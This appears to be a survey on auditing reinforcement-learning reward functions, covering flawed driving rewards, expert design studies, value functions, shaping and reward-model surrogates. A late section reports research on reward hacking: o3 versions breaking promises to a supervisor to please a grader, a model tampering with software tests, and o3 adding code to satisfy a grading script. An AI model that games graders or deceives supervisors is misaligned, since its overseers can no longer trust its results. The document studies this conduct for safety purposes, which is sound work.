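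*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 people with no background in AI understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, maps of what the agent was paying attention to, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars gave people the most insight into subtle points, such as the agent's "paranoia", but different situations in the game called for different explanations.

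The bars showed expected future rewards, so they were closer to a value function than to a reward formula. Even so, accurate information about rewards alone did not give most of these people a clearly better understanding of the agent.

### Reading with a computer's help

Auditors can use software to help them read a formula. It can calculate the formula's output instantly, which saves most of the time that Slack and colleagues measured. De Franca and colleagues want symbolic regression programs to supply plots, estimates of uncertainty and partial derivatives with each formula. A partial derivative shows how fast the score changes as one feature changes, so it would reveal the sign changes that interactions can hide.

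The warning in the apartment experiment was also a simple and effective reading aid. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone wants to see them.

A language model could help by translating a long formula into plain English and suggesting inputs that might break it. The translation might be wrong. For the earlier reward $2a + 3b - 4ab$, it might include the false claim that worked examples always raise the score. An auditor can disprove this by scoring an explanation full of diagrams twice, with and without worked examples. Auditors can check specific claims about much longer formulas in the same way, so length is less of an obstacle than it was for the people in these experiments.

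This kind of help would not replace what the doctors knew about the pneumonia patients. A language model might recognise that asthma is dangerous and question the rule, but the auditor would still have to ask the hospital whether it sends patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

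## Reward functions written or learned as formulas

Developers of robots and game-playing agents often write the reward by hand as a sum of a few weighted terms. Researchers have audited some of these rewards and watched experts write others, so there is direct evidence of how often people notice faults in a short formula.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. They studied ten of them closely and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning.

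| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, as well as measuring results? | 13 of 19 papers, including one with a penalty for changing lanes |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
| Can an agent exploit a loophole? | A racing car kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
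| Is an outcome missing? | Example: no term for passengers' comfort |
| Do two terms count the same thing? | Example: a collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task? | 9 of 10 papers |

One reward, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts up to 2 points for entering the other lane and up to 2 for driving on the pavement. A collision that does the maximum damage subtracts 0.00002, the same amount the reward gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and then crashes in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a parked car scores 0.

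### A crash every 110 metres

Only two of the nine rewards scored staying parked above a certain crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the share of trips that succeed. Driving and parking score equally when

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}.$$

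One of the two rewards is for turning at a road junction. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. A successful turn takes about 4 seconds, or 20 time steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves loses 0.01 at each of the 100 steps before the 20-second limit and scores −1. The equation gives

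$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835,$$

which is about five successful turns for every crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long and the failed one covers half of that, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

The other reward, the most cautious of the nine, had a limit of one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash about 2,000 times less often than that. Readers can check the calculation of this limit too. The appendix prints a total of −515.7 for a crash under this reward, but the formula and the stated speed give about −2,342, and only the second total produces the 1.02-kilometre limit.

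By the same equation, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 for the junction reward to require 2,000 kilometres between crashes. Some developers would object that a car that still drives badly would then learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

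The researchers could calculate all this because the rewards were formulas. They needed only a route length, an average speed and a time limit, without specifying what the car did at each moment. To run the same check on a neural reward, they would have needed detailed recordings of each trip for the network to score.

However, these flawed formulas had already appeared in leading conferences and journals. Reviewers of nine of the ten papers didn't have the full task description, so they may not have been able to repeat the calculation. The designers had the description, but they judged their rewards by watching the trained cars. This catches a car that drives in circles but is less likely to reveal that the reward ranks crashing above parking, because a designer trying to get a car to drive has little reason to compare the two.

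*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks. It calls for an automatic framework, arguing that people can't realistically work out by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty.

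The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise describes the task exactly.

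These rewards are very easy to read, yet 53% of the experts submitted one that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, meaning that the highest-scoring policy was not the best one for the task. One participant chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry only, 0.5 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The order looks sensible, and the reward works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners, but when they are in opposite corners the highest-scoring policy is to stay hungry.

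The difference comes from the distance between food and water, which ranged from three to nine steps on this participant's grid. An agent that has just drunk has a 73% chance of walking three steps without getting thirsty again, but only a 39% chance of walking nine. By a rough calculation, going back and forth for food earns about 0.6 points per step on the shortest route and 0.4 on the longest, while staying by the water earns about 0.45 on either. The four numbers don't include distance, so nobody could find this fault by reading them alone.

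Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that an agent collects rewards repeatedly, which is why a small bonus for a mediocre state can add up to more than a large bonus that is hard to reach.

The experts also tended to fit their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. One of them discarded a reward with which the DDQN algorithm kept the agent free of hunger for 138,092 of a million training steps, and submitted one with which it did so for 1,031.

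In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with two values of the discount factor, a setting that makes later rewards count for less. The rankings of the reward functions under the two values were almost uncorrelated (0.07). To predict whether a reward function will produce a capable agent, an auditor therefore needs to know the algorithm and its settings as well as the formula.

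The experts had an hour to write a reward function and train agents with it, and nobody asked them to audit anyone else's. A careful reader with more time might have found more of the faults.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closer to testing readers. They propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several recorded runs of a task, called trajectories, and the reward ranks the same runs by their total scores. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in the opposite order, then, without ties, the coefficient is

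$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected score of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. These two options, a certain success and a certain crash form six pairs. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

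The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, many of them written by the experts in the earlier study. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better at the task. The practitioners could always see both formulas, a ranking of 12 runs and videos of those runs. With only these, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95%. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

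This study is the most direct evidence on whether specialists can judge a reward by reading it, and the results aren't encouraging. But it was small, and three participants chose correctly every time without the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues also picked pairs of rewards that were likely to mislead, such as rewards on different scales. The study also favoured the coefficient by using a ranking based on the game's true measure of success, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

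The coefficient, which was the aid that helped these readers most, uses only the total scores, so an auditor can calculate it as easily for a neural reward as for a formula. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reported coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88 for rewards that five methods had learned for simulated robots.

The coefficient depends on having enough rankings. For Hungry Thirsty, 12 runs gave nearly the same results as 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter rewards for a racing game and found that it predicted people's later preferences reliably only once the dataset reached a certain size. The project's main experiments collected at most 40 comparisons, probably too few for the filter to help much.

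### Rewards learned from demonstrations and preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, developers infer a reward from recordings of experts instead of writing one. In the traditional version, people choose the features, and the algorithm finds weights that give the experts' behaviour a high score. The output is a weighted sum, so the problems with correlated features apply to it.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes a small program with gaps in it, and an algorithm infers the values that fill them. Because a person chose the program's structure, a reader starts with a good idea of what each part is for. Sapora and colleagues' GRACE needs less human input because a language model writes the whole program. They claim that people can inspect and verify the program, but they base this on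 its format rather than on tests with readers.

Other methods learn from comparisons. The computer scientist Tom Bewley and his co-authors developed reward trees, which ask a series of questions about single features and end in a fixed reward. A tree for flying might ask whether the aircraft is below 100 metres and then whether it is descending, and give −5 if both are true. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) describes four stages for building one:

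1. Estimate a total score for each recorded trajectory from people's choices between pairs.
2. Use these totals to estimate a reward for each leaf, the end point of a series of questions.
3. Grow the tree by adding questions.
4. Prune the tree to make it smaller.

Each question in a tree uses only one feature because rules that mix several are much harder to read. *Reward Learning with Trees* found that the trees were broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks with many features, and that they still performed well when the preference data were scarce or partly wrong. This is good evidence that a readable reward can perform nearly as well as a neural one, at least where someone can supply meaningful features.

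The evidence on auditing is weaker. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* used the trees to explore and debug what the system had learned, but the people who did the debugging had also built the method. The aircraft paper says that one of its design choices makes the final tree easier to interpret, but calls this finding anecdotal.

### Code written by language models

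Language models can write a reward function from a description of the task, without demonstrations or comparisons. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml et al., 2024) tested this on four Atari games. GPT-4 Turbo received a few sentences about each game and a list of its objects with properties such as position and size. It first wrote small functions for relations between objects, such as whether two had collided, then combined them into a reward function in Python and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. The method uses the model's first attempt and doesn't search for a better one.

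The researchers trained agents on these rewards and measured their performance by the real game score. They compared these agents with ones trained on that score, not on a neural reward model. The table also includes a simpler version of the method without the steps for relations and rescaling.

| Game | Trained on game score | Trained on OCALM's reward | Simpler version | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
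| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

Agents trained on OCALM's rewards scored nearly as well as agents trained on the game's own score in Freeway and Pong, and reached 59% of their score in Seaquest. The Skiing results show little about the rewards, since even agents trained on the game's own score did worse than random play.

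In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. OCALM's reward gives 1 point for reaching the top of the screen and −1 for hitting a car, plus a tenth of a "progress" score. To understand the progress score, an auditor has to read the function that calculates it. If that function measured the chicken's height on the screen instead of its movement, a chicken waiting just below the top would earn almost 0.1 at every step, so waiting there for eleven steps would earn more than reaching the top.

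The simpler version scored zero in Freeway because its code failed to identify which chicken the player controls. Kaufmann and colleagues could trace the failure to a specific bug, which is an advantage of rewards written as code. But they cite the bug to explain training that had already failed, so the case doesn't show that a reader would have caught it in advance. They could have tested this by giving programmers the working and broken rewards and asking which one had a fault. Instead, they argue that the rewards are interpretable by pointing to the comments in the code and clear function names such as "has_reached_top".

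Other systems revise the code over several rounds. Eureka, for example, gives the language model the environment's source code and uses training results to improve the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites others, including RF-Agent, which uses tree search, and REvolve, which uses human feedback.

Revising the code doesn't remove the failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from Eureka and another system, URDP, on 20 robot manipulation tasks.

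| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learned almost nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The agent earned a high reward but failed the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

The second kind of failure is more dangerous, because a developer who looked only at the reward would think training had succeeded. Someone could have read the code for all these rewards, but the study identified the failures by comparing rewards with success rates during training, so it doesn't show how many could have been predicted by reading it.

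### Symbolic Reward Machines

A reward that depends only on the current situation can't represent a task whose steps an agent must complete in order. A reward machine can, because it has a small set of internal states that record how far the agent has got. Suppose a robot must visit the left office for a reward of 1, then the right office for 2, and then return to its starting point for 10. The machine moves to a new state after each of these steps, so entering the right office first earns nothing.

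Older reward machines read labels such as "left office", which someone had to program for each environment. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace the labels with conditions on the robot's coordinates, such as $5 \le x < 6$. Their method learns the machine from the situations and rewards that the agent encounters:

1. Start with a machine that has one state, and train the agent with it.
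2. When the machine predicts a different reward from the one the agent receives, save that run as a counterexample.
3. Use a constraint solver to find the machine with the fewest states that fits every counterexample.
4. Restart training with the new machine.

The user chooses the general form of the conditions and how many conditions each state can have, and the solver finds the numbers. The trained agents reached the best possible score on a grid, and did well but fell short of it with continuous positions. A standard neural method that was given the last 100 positions did much worse on the same tasks. That method had no separate model of the reward, so the result doesn't compare a symbolic reward with a neural one.

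The researchers knew the true machines, so they could check what the method had learned. In one learned version for the office task, the robot earns 10 points for returning to the start and the machine then stays in the same state. The task ends as soon as the robot earns the points, so it can't collect them twice, and the machine gives the same rewards as the true one in every possible run. A reader would still see an obvious loophole, because the robot appears able to stand there and collect 10 points at every step.

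With continuous positions, one learned machine put the edges of the left office up to 0.002 units from their true positions, so it gave the wrong reward in a few very thin strips. The paper's diagram rounds the boundaries to two decimal places, so an auditor who needed the exact limits would have to read the unrounded machine.

Software can help with that. The conditions only compare coordinates with fixed numbers, so Richardson's theorem doesn't apply and a solver can always determine whether two of them overlap. Krug and Neider also describe the conditions as more interpretable than those of older reward machines, but they didn't test this with users. A label such as "left office" is easier to read than a range of coordinates, but an auditor would have to check the code that assigns it, whereas they can compare coordinates directly with a floor plan.

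## From a readable reward to the value function and behaviour it produces

An auditor can see where a robot earns its points by comparing the reward's coordinates with a floor plan. To predict what the robot will do everywhere else, the auditor needs the value function (the expected future reward from each position), which can be long and complicated even when the reward fits on one line.

### A one-line reward in a small maze

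Suppose a robot earns 1 point for stepping onto the exit of a maze and nothing for any other move. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies that point by 0.9. If the shortest route from a square to the exit takes $d$ steps, the square's value under the best policy is

$$V = 0.9^{\,d-1}.$$

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.59 | wall | exit |
| Centre | 0.66 | wall | 1.00 |
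| Bottom | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The top left square is two squares from the exit, but the robot has to take six steps to get around the wall. If someone removes the upper wall square, the reward function stays the same, but the route shrinks to two steps and the value of the top left square rises from 0.59 to 0.90. The value of the square below it rises from 0.66 to 0.81.

In an empty grid, the value would have a short formula, because $d$ would be the number of rows plus the number of columns to the exit. Each wall that forces a detour makes that formula wrong for some squares, so a formula based on coordinates has to get longer as the maze grows. A short computer program can find $d$ in any maze by working outwards from the exit, but it needs the map as an input. An auditor could read the program quickly but would still have to run it to learn the value of any square.

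Zhu, Huang and Russell proved in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this gap can be very large. One of their examples works like a row of lamps. At each move the agent flips any two of them, and it earns a point when all the lamps are off. Flipping two lamps never changes whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even, so the value is zero whenever that number is odd. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can check that every lamp is off using few logic gates. But to compute the value they must tell odd from even, and the number of gates this takes grows faster than any power of the number of lamps.

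A person can tell odd from even by counting, so this example is hard only for shallow circuits. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs harder examples by building logic puzzles into the environment. The reward and the rules of movement stay simple, but finding the optimal policy or value is NP-complete, like checking the limits on a ReLU network's output. In another class of environments, the best action is also easy to compute, and only the value is hard to compute.

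Those environments were designed to be difficult, but Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in five standard simulated robots. They trained small neural networks of equal size to predict the reward, the robot's next state and the value of each action. On all five robots, the errors were much larger for the value than for the other two. The "true" values came from another learning algorithm, so some of the error may reflect that algorithm's mistakes.

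### Value functions as formulas

Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to write value functions as formulas anyway. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, using a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The reward is minus the angle between the pendulum and the upright position. Their most successful method works as follows:

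1. Start with a value of zero everywhere.
2. For each of 961 sample states, try 11 motor voltages. For each voltage, add the immediate reward to 0.95 times the current formula's value for the next state, and keep the highest total.
3. Use symbolic regression to find a new formula that fits these 961 totals.
4. Repeat the last two steps 50 times, then choose the best formula, for example by its success in simulations.

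In 28 of 30 runs, Kubalík and colleagues obtained a value function formula that could be used to swing the pendulum up from every starting position tested. The example they print has 100 parameters, compared with 3,791 and 122,101 for two neural alternatives. They call their value functions "compact, human-readable and mathematically tractable".

The formula is more compact than the networks, but it combines its two inputs, the pendulum's angle and speed, in cubes, sixth powers and square roots. One term includes the cube of $0.043x_2 - 3.5x_1 + 11$, which has no obvious physical meaning. A reader would learn more from plotting the formula than from reading it, and they could plot a neural value function with two inputs just as easily.

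The best version of the method succeeded fully in only 5 of 30 runs on a task with two linked pendulums and four inputs. The task was also hard for the conventional method, which worked from 3 of 13 starting positions. Kubalík and colleagues also found that a formula could nearly satisfy the equation that defines the optimal value and still control the system badly, so an auditor can't judge a value formula by its average error alone.

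### Piece counts and AlphaZero

Chess also has a very short reward, since only the result of the game counts. Its value function is the expected result from each position, and people have approximated it for centuries by counting pieces. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned its own estimate by playing against itself.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), researchers fitted a formula to that estimate:

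$$\hat v = \tanh(w_1c_1 + \dots + w_5c_5 + b),$$

where the $c$'s are the differences between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used 100,000 positions and repeated the fit at different stages of training. After 128,000 training steps, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. Another version used broader concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material gained weight first, followed by mobility, threats and the safety of the king.

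The formula's weights can look sensible even if it approximates the network poorly. For example, a formula that only counts chess pieces gives the same score to every position with the same pieces, even when the player who is a rook ahead is about to be checkmated.

The researchers used a linear formula to predict Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's internal activity, and it accounted for more than 75% of the variation in that score. This shows how much of a human-designed evaluation can be read out of the network, but it doesn't measure how much of the network's own evaluation people can describe using concepts they have names for.

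Among the remaining errors, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its scoring formula doesn't have to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. What a value formula must include therefore depends on the search that uses it, and an auditor who reads the formula without the search code may misjudge what it leaves out.

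The network may also use some concepts that people have no names for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. The researchers then had four leading grandmasters study example positions to see whether people could understand and apply the new concepts.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

Developers can simplify the value function by moving some of its complexity into the reward, often by adding hints such as points for getting closer to the exit. A carelessly designed hint creates a loophole if the robot can collect the points repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

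In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of hint, potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. The developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for states that end the task. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns its original reward plus

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

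Suppose a building has three states: a hall, a corridor and an exit. The original reward is 1 for reaching the exit, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Version A gives the hall a potential of 0.9 and the corridor 1. Version B gives the hall 0 and the corridor −5.

| Move | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Corridor to hall | 0 | −0.19 | 5 |
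| Corridor to exit | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The best policy is the same in all three columns, although they look like different objectives. Version A gives no reward for reaching the exit and penalises wasted moves, while version B seems to offer a large bonus for turning back. But in version B, a robot that walks from the hall to the corridor and back gets $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. Going straight to the exit gives $-4.5 + 0.9 \times 6 = 0.9$, the same as under the original reward.

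This works because the potential added at each step is subtracted at the next. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the policy can't affect it.

Shaping subtracts the potential from the value function. The potentials in version A are the optimal values, so the new optimal value is zero everywhere and the robot only has to avoid penalties. In a large maze, a reward like this would penalise mistaken moves at every square, but it would also be as complicated as the map.

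### What data leave undetermined

If different rewards lead to the same behaviour, watching an expert can't show which one the expert had in mind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even in unlimited amounts.

| Data | What can change without affecting the data |
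|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same best actions |
| Actions with random mistakes that follow a known pattern | Shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Choices between complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for moves that never occur |
| Choices between parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible moves |

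The last two rows assume that people's choices follow a model like Bradley–Terry exactly. Under such a model, how often people mistakenly choose the worse run shows how much better the other run is. If they always chose the better run, the data would only rank the runs.

The way a reward function divides reward among outcomes can cause problems when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery robot tries to climb a ramp and reaches the top half the time. A reward of 10 for reaching the top and 0 for slipping averages 5, as does a reward of −20 for reaching the top and 30 for slipping. The two produce the same behaviour, but if new tyres stop the robot from slipping, the average becomes 10 under the first and −20 under the second.

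Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever the new environment's rules differ from the old ones, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can have any average. The result applies only to rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as they do here. A developer who learns a reward in a simulator and uses it on a real robot could face this problem. Reading the learned formula would at least reveal a bonus for slipping.

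### Choosing the most readable version

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use shaping to make rewards easier to read. Their method searches for a potential that gives the simplest equivalent reward, where measures of simplicity include how close rewards are to zero and how little they change from one step to the next. It uses only the reward's outputs, so it also works on neural rewards.

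They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. They disguised this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. In each case the method recovered something close to the original reward. A simpler equivalent helps most in cases like this, because there is a short objective to recover once the shaping is removed.

Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations on the same grid remained hard to read. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learning algorithms had made real errors, which no shaping could remove. The results were better for a simulated car that must drive up a hill, especially when the simulated preferences already rewarded progress. The evidence is heat maps and graphs, with no tests on readers.

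The simplest equivalent reward can also hide the one the developers used for training. In the three-state example, the absolute values of the rewards for the four moves add up to 1 for the original, 0.28 for version A and 15.5 for version B. No potential gives a total below 0.28, so a search for the smallest total, with the moves weighted equally, would choose version A. An auditor would then read a list of penalties, although the developers had trained the robot with a positive reward for reaching the exit.

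That difference matters because training rarely finds a perfect policy. A robot that wanders randomly learns nothing under the original reward until it reaches the exit, whereas version A gives it feedback on its first wasted step. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that equivalent rewards can therefore lead to different trained policies.

Equivalence also depends on the discount factor. If developers trained the robot on version B with a discount factor of 0.99, each round trip between the hall and the corridor would earn $-4.5 + 0.99 \times 5 = 0.45$. Repeating it forever would be worth about 22.6, compared with 1.44 for going to the exit. An auditor should therefore read the original training reward alongside any simplified version and check which discount factor the developers used.

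### Short rewards that systems exploited

Agents do find loops like this. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and never finished the race. The blog post *Reward Function Design* uses the case as an example of specification gaming, in which a reward function rewards behaviour its designers didn't want.

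Someone reading the scoring rule could have noticed that it gave no points for finishing the race. They could not have seen that circling would score more points than racing without also knowing where the targets were and how quickly they came back.

Language models exploit short checks too. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models trained to answer multiple-choice medical questions. A program rewarded correct answers in a required format. The developers also wanted the models to reason first, but the reward didn't depend on that. The models learned to answer early without detailed reasoning, or to put their reasoning in the wrong part of the reply.

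*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the checking program accepts, so a correct answer without reasoning is not a hack. An auditor who tested only whether the program recognised correct answers would therefore miss the medical case.

Auditors can, however, test short checks with little effort before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined programs that check mathematics, code and requests to software tools. Realistic bugs made these programs accept whole groups of wrong answers, and automated searches learned to produce them. The paper recommends running each checker on many generated inputs, comparing it with a stricter version, and inspecting the cases where the two disagree.

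Researchers disagree about how much training makes exploitation worse, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study, random errors in up to 20% of the checks barely affected performance. Another suggests that the wrong programs models wrote after training were ones they already produced before it. Other studies found that training amplified a small initial tendency to cheat, and that systematic errors in the checker stalled training or made it collapse. An auditor who finds a flaw in a check can't tell from the check alone how often a model will exploit it.

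### What the trained model pursues

Even a flawless reward doesn't fully determine what a system learns. Researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In one well-known opening position, two of the networks strongly favoured one reply and the other two strongly favoured another. The replies are about equally good, so this difference was harmless.

It is more harmful when a system learns the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Someone who read the reward would have understood the objective correctly but been wrong about what the agent had learned to do.

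*Reward Function Design* explains how this can happen in systems that plan ahead. These systems evaluate a plan with their learned value function before the reward function scores the result. The post compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but they judge the plan to be bad, so they never get the reward.

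Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether language models learn to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores them. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Changing only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous, because a model might assume that its users or developers wanted the same thing.

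Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
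|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and even EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two versions of a different model, gpt-oss-120b: the original and one that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing software tests. The trained version had learned to tamper with the tests. On one choice of coding style, swapping the grader's preference with another party's changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the trained version's by 86.

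The o3 results come from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the results are good evidence that a model can learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the goal the grader was meant to represent. This can happen whether the grader is a neural network or a short program, so auditing the objective can't rule it out.

A readable objective still helps auditors investigate. An auditor who knows exactly what a check rewards can construct tasks where the reward and the developers' intention conflict, then see which one the model follows. But the model may be able to read the check too. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 found a grading script among the files it could access and added unrelated code because the script checked for it.

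## Auditing a neural reward model directly or through a fitted formula

An auditor can read a grading script line by line, but can't read a neural reward model that way. The auditor can instead fit a surrogate formula to the network's scores and read the formula, or test the network directly by giving it chosen inputs or examining its internal calculations.

### Fitting a formula to a network's scores

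Fitting a surrogate formula takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts and replies, and record the reward model's score for each reply.
2. Measure named features of each reply, such as its length or the number of apologies.
3. Discard the features that have little effect on the score.
4. Search for a short formula that predicts the scores from the remaining features.
5. Compare the formula with the model on replies that played no part in the search.

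Fitting a formula to a neural reward model's scores is in one respect easier than fitting one to people's ratings. The network always gives the same reply the same score, and the auditor can score as many replies as the budget allows, including ones written to distinguish between two formulas that fit equally well.

Choosing the features is hard because the formula can't include anything the auditor didn't measure, even if the network responds to it. But the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of features, so measuring everything makes the search impractical. *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (2024) deals with this by ranking features by their influence on a trained network and passing only the top ones to the formula search. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*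 (2023) used PySR to fit formulas to neural policies on a random sample of the situations the policies met in training, so the fits used no data from situations that never came up.

Researchers often report a formula's fidelity to the network as $R^2$, which can be misleading for reward models. Suppose differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in the network's scores. A formula that predicts only each prompt's average score has an $R^2$ of 0.8, but it can't rank two replies to the same prompt, and the training data determine only such rankings. A better measure is how often the formula and the network prefer the same reply.

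Researchers who imitate policies use a similar measure. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a 199-node decision tree to a neural policy for switching connections in a power grid. The tree chose the same action as the policy in 78.3% of test states. A collection of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched the policy in only 63.3%, so a larger surrogate isn't necessarily more faithful.

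### Attempts on reward and preference models

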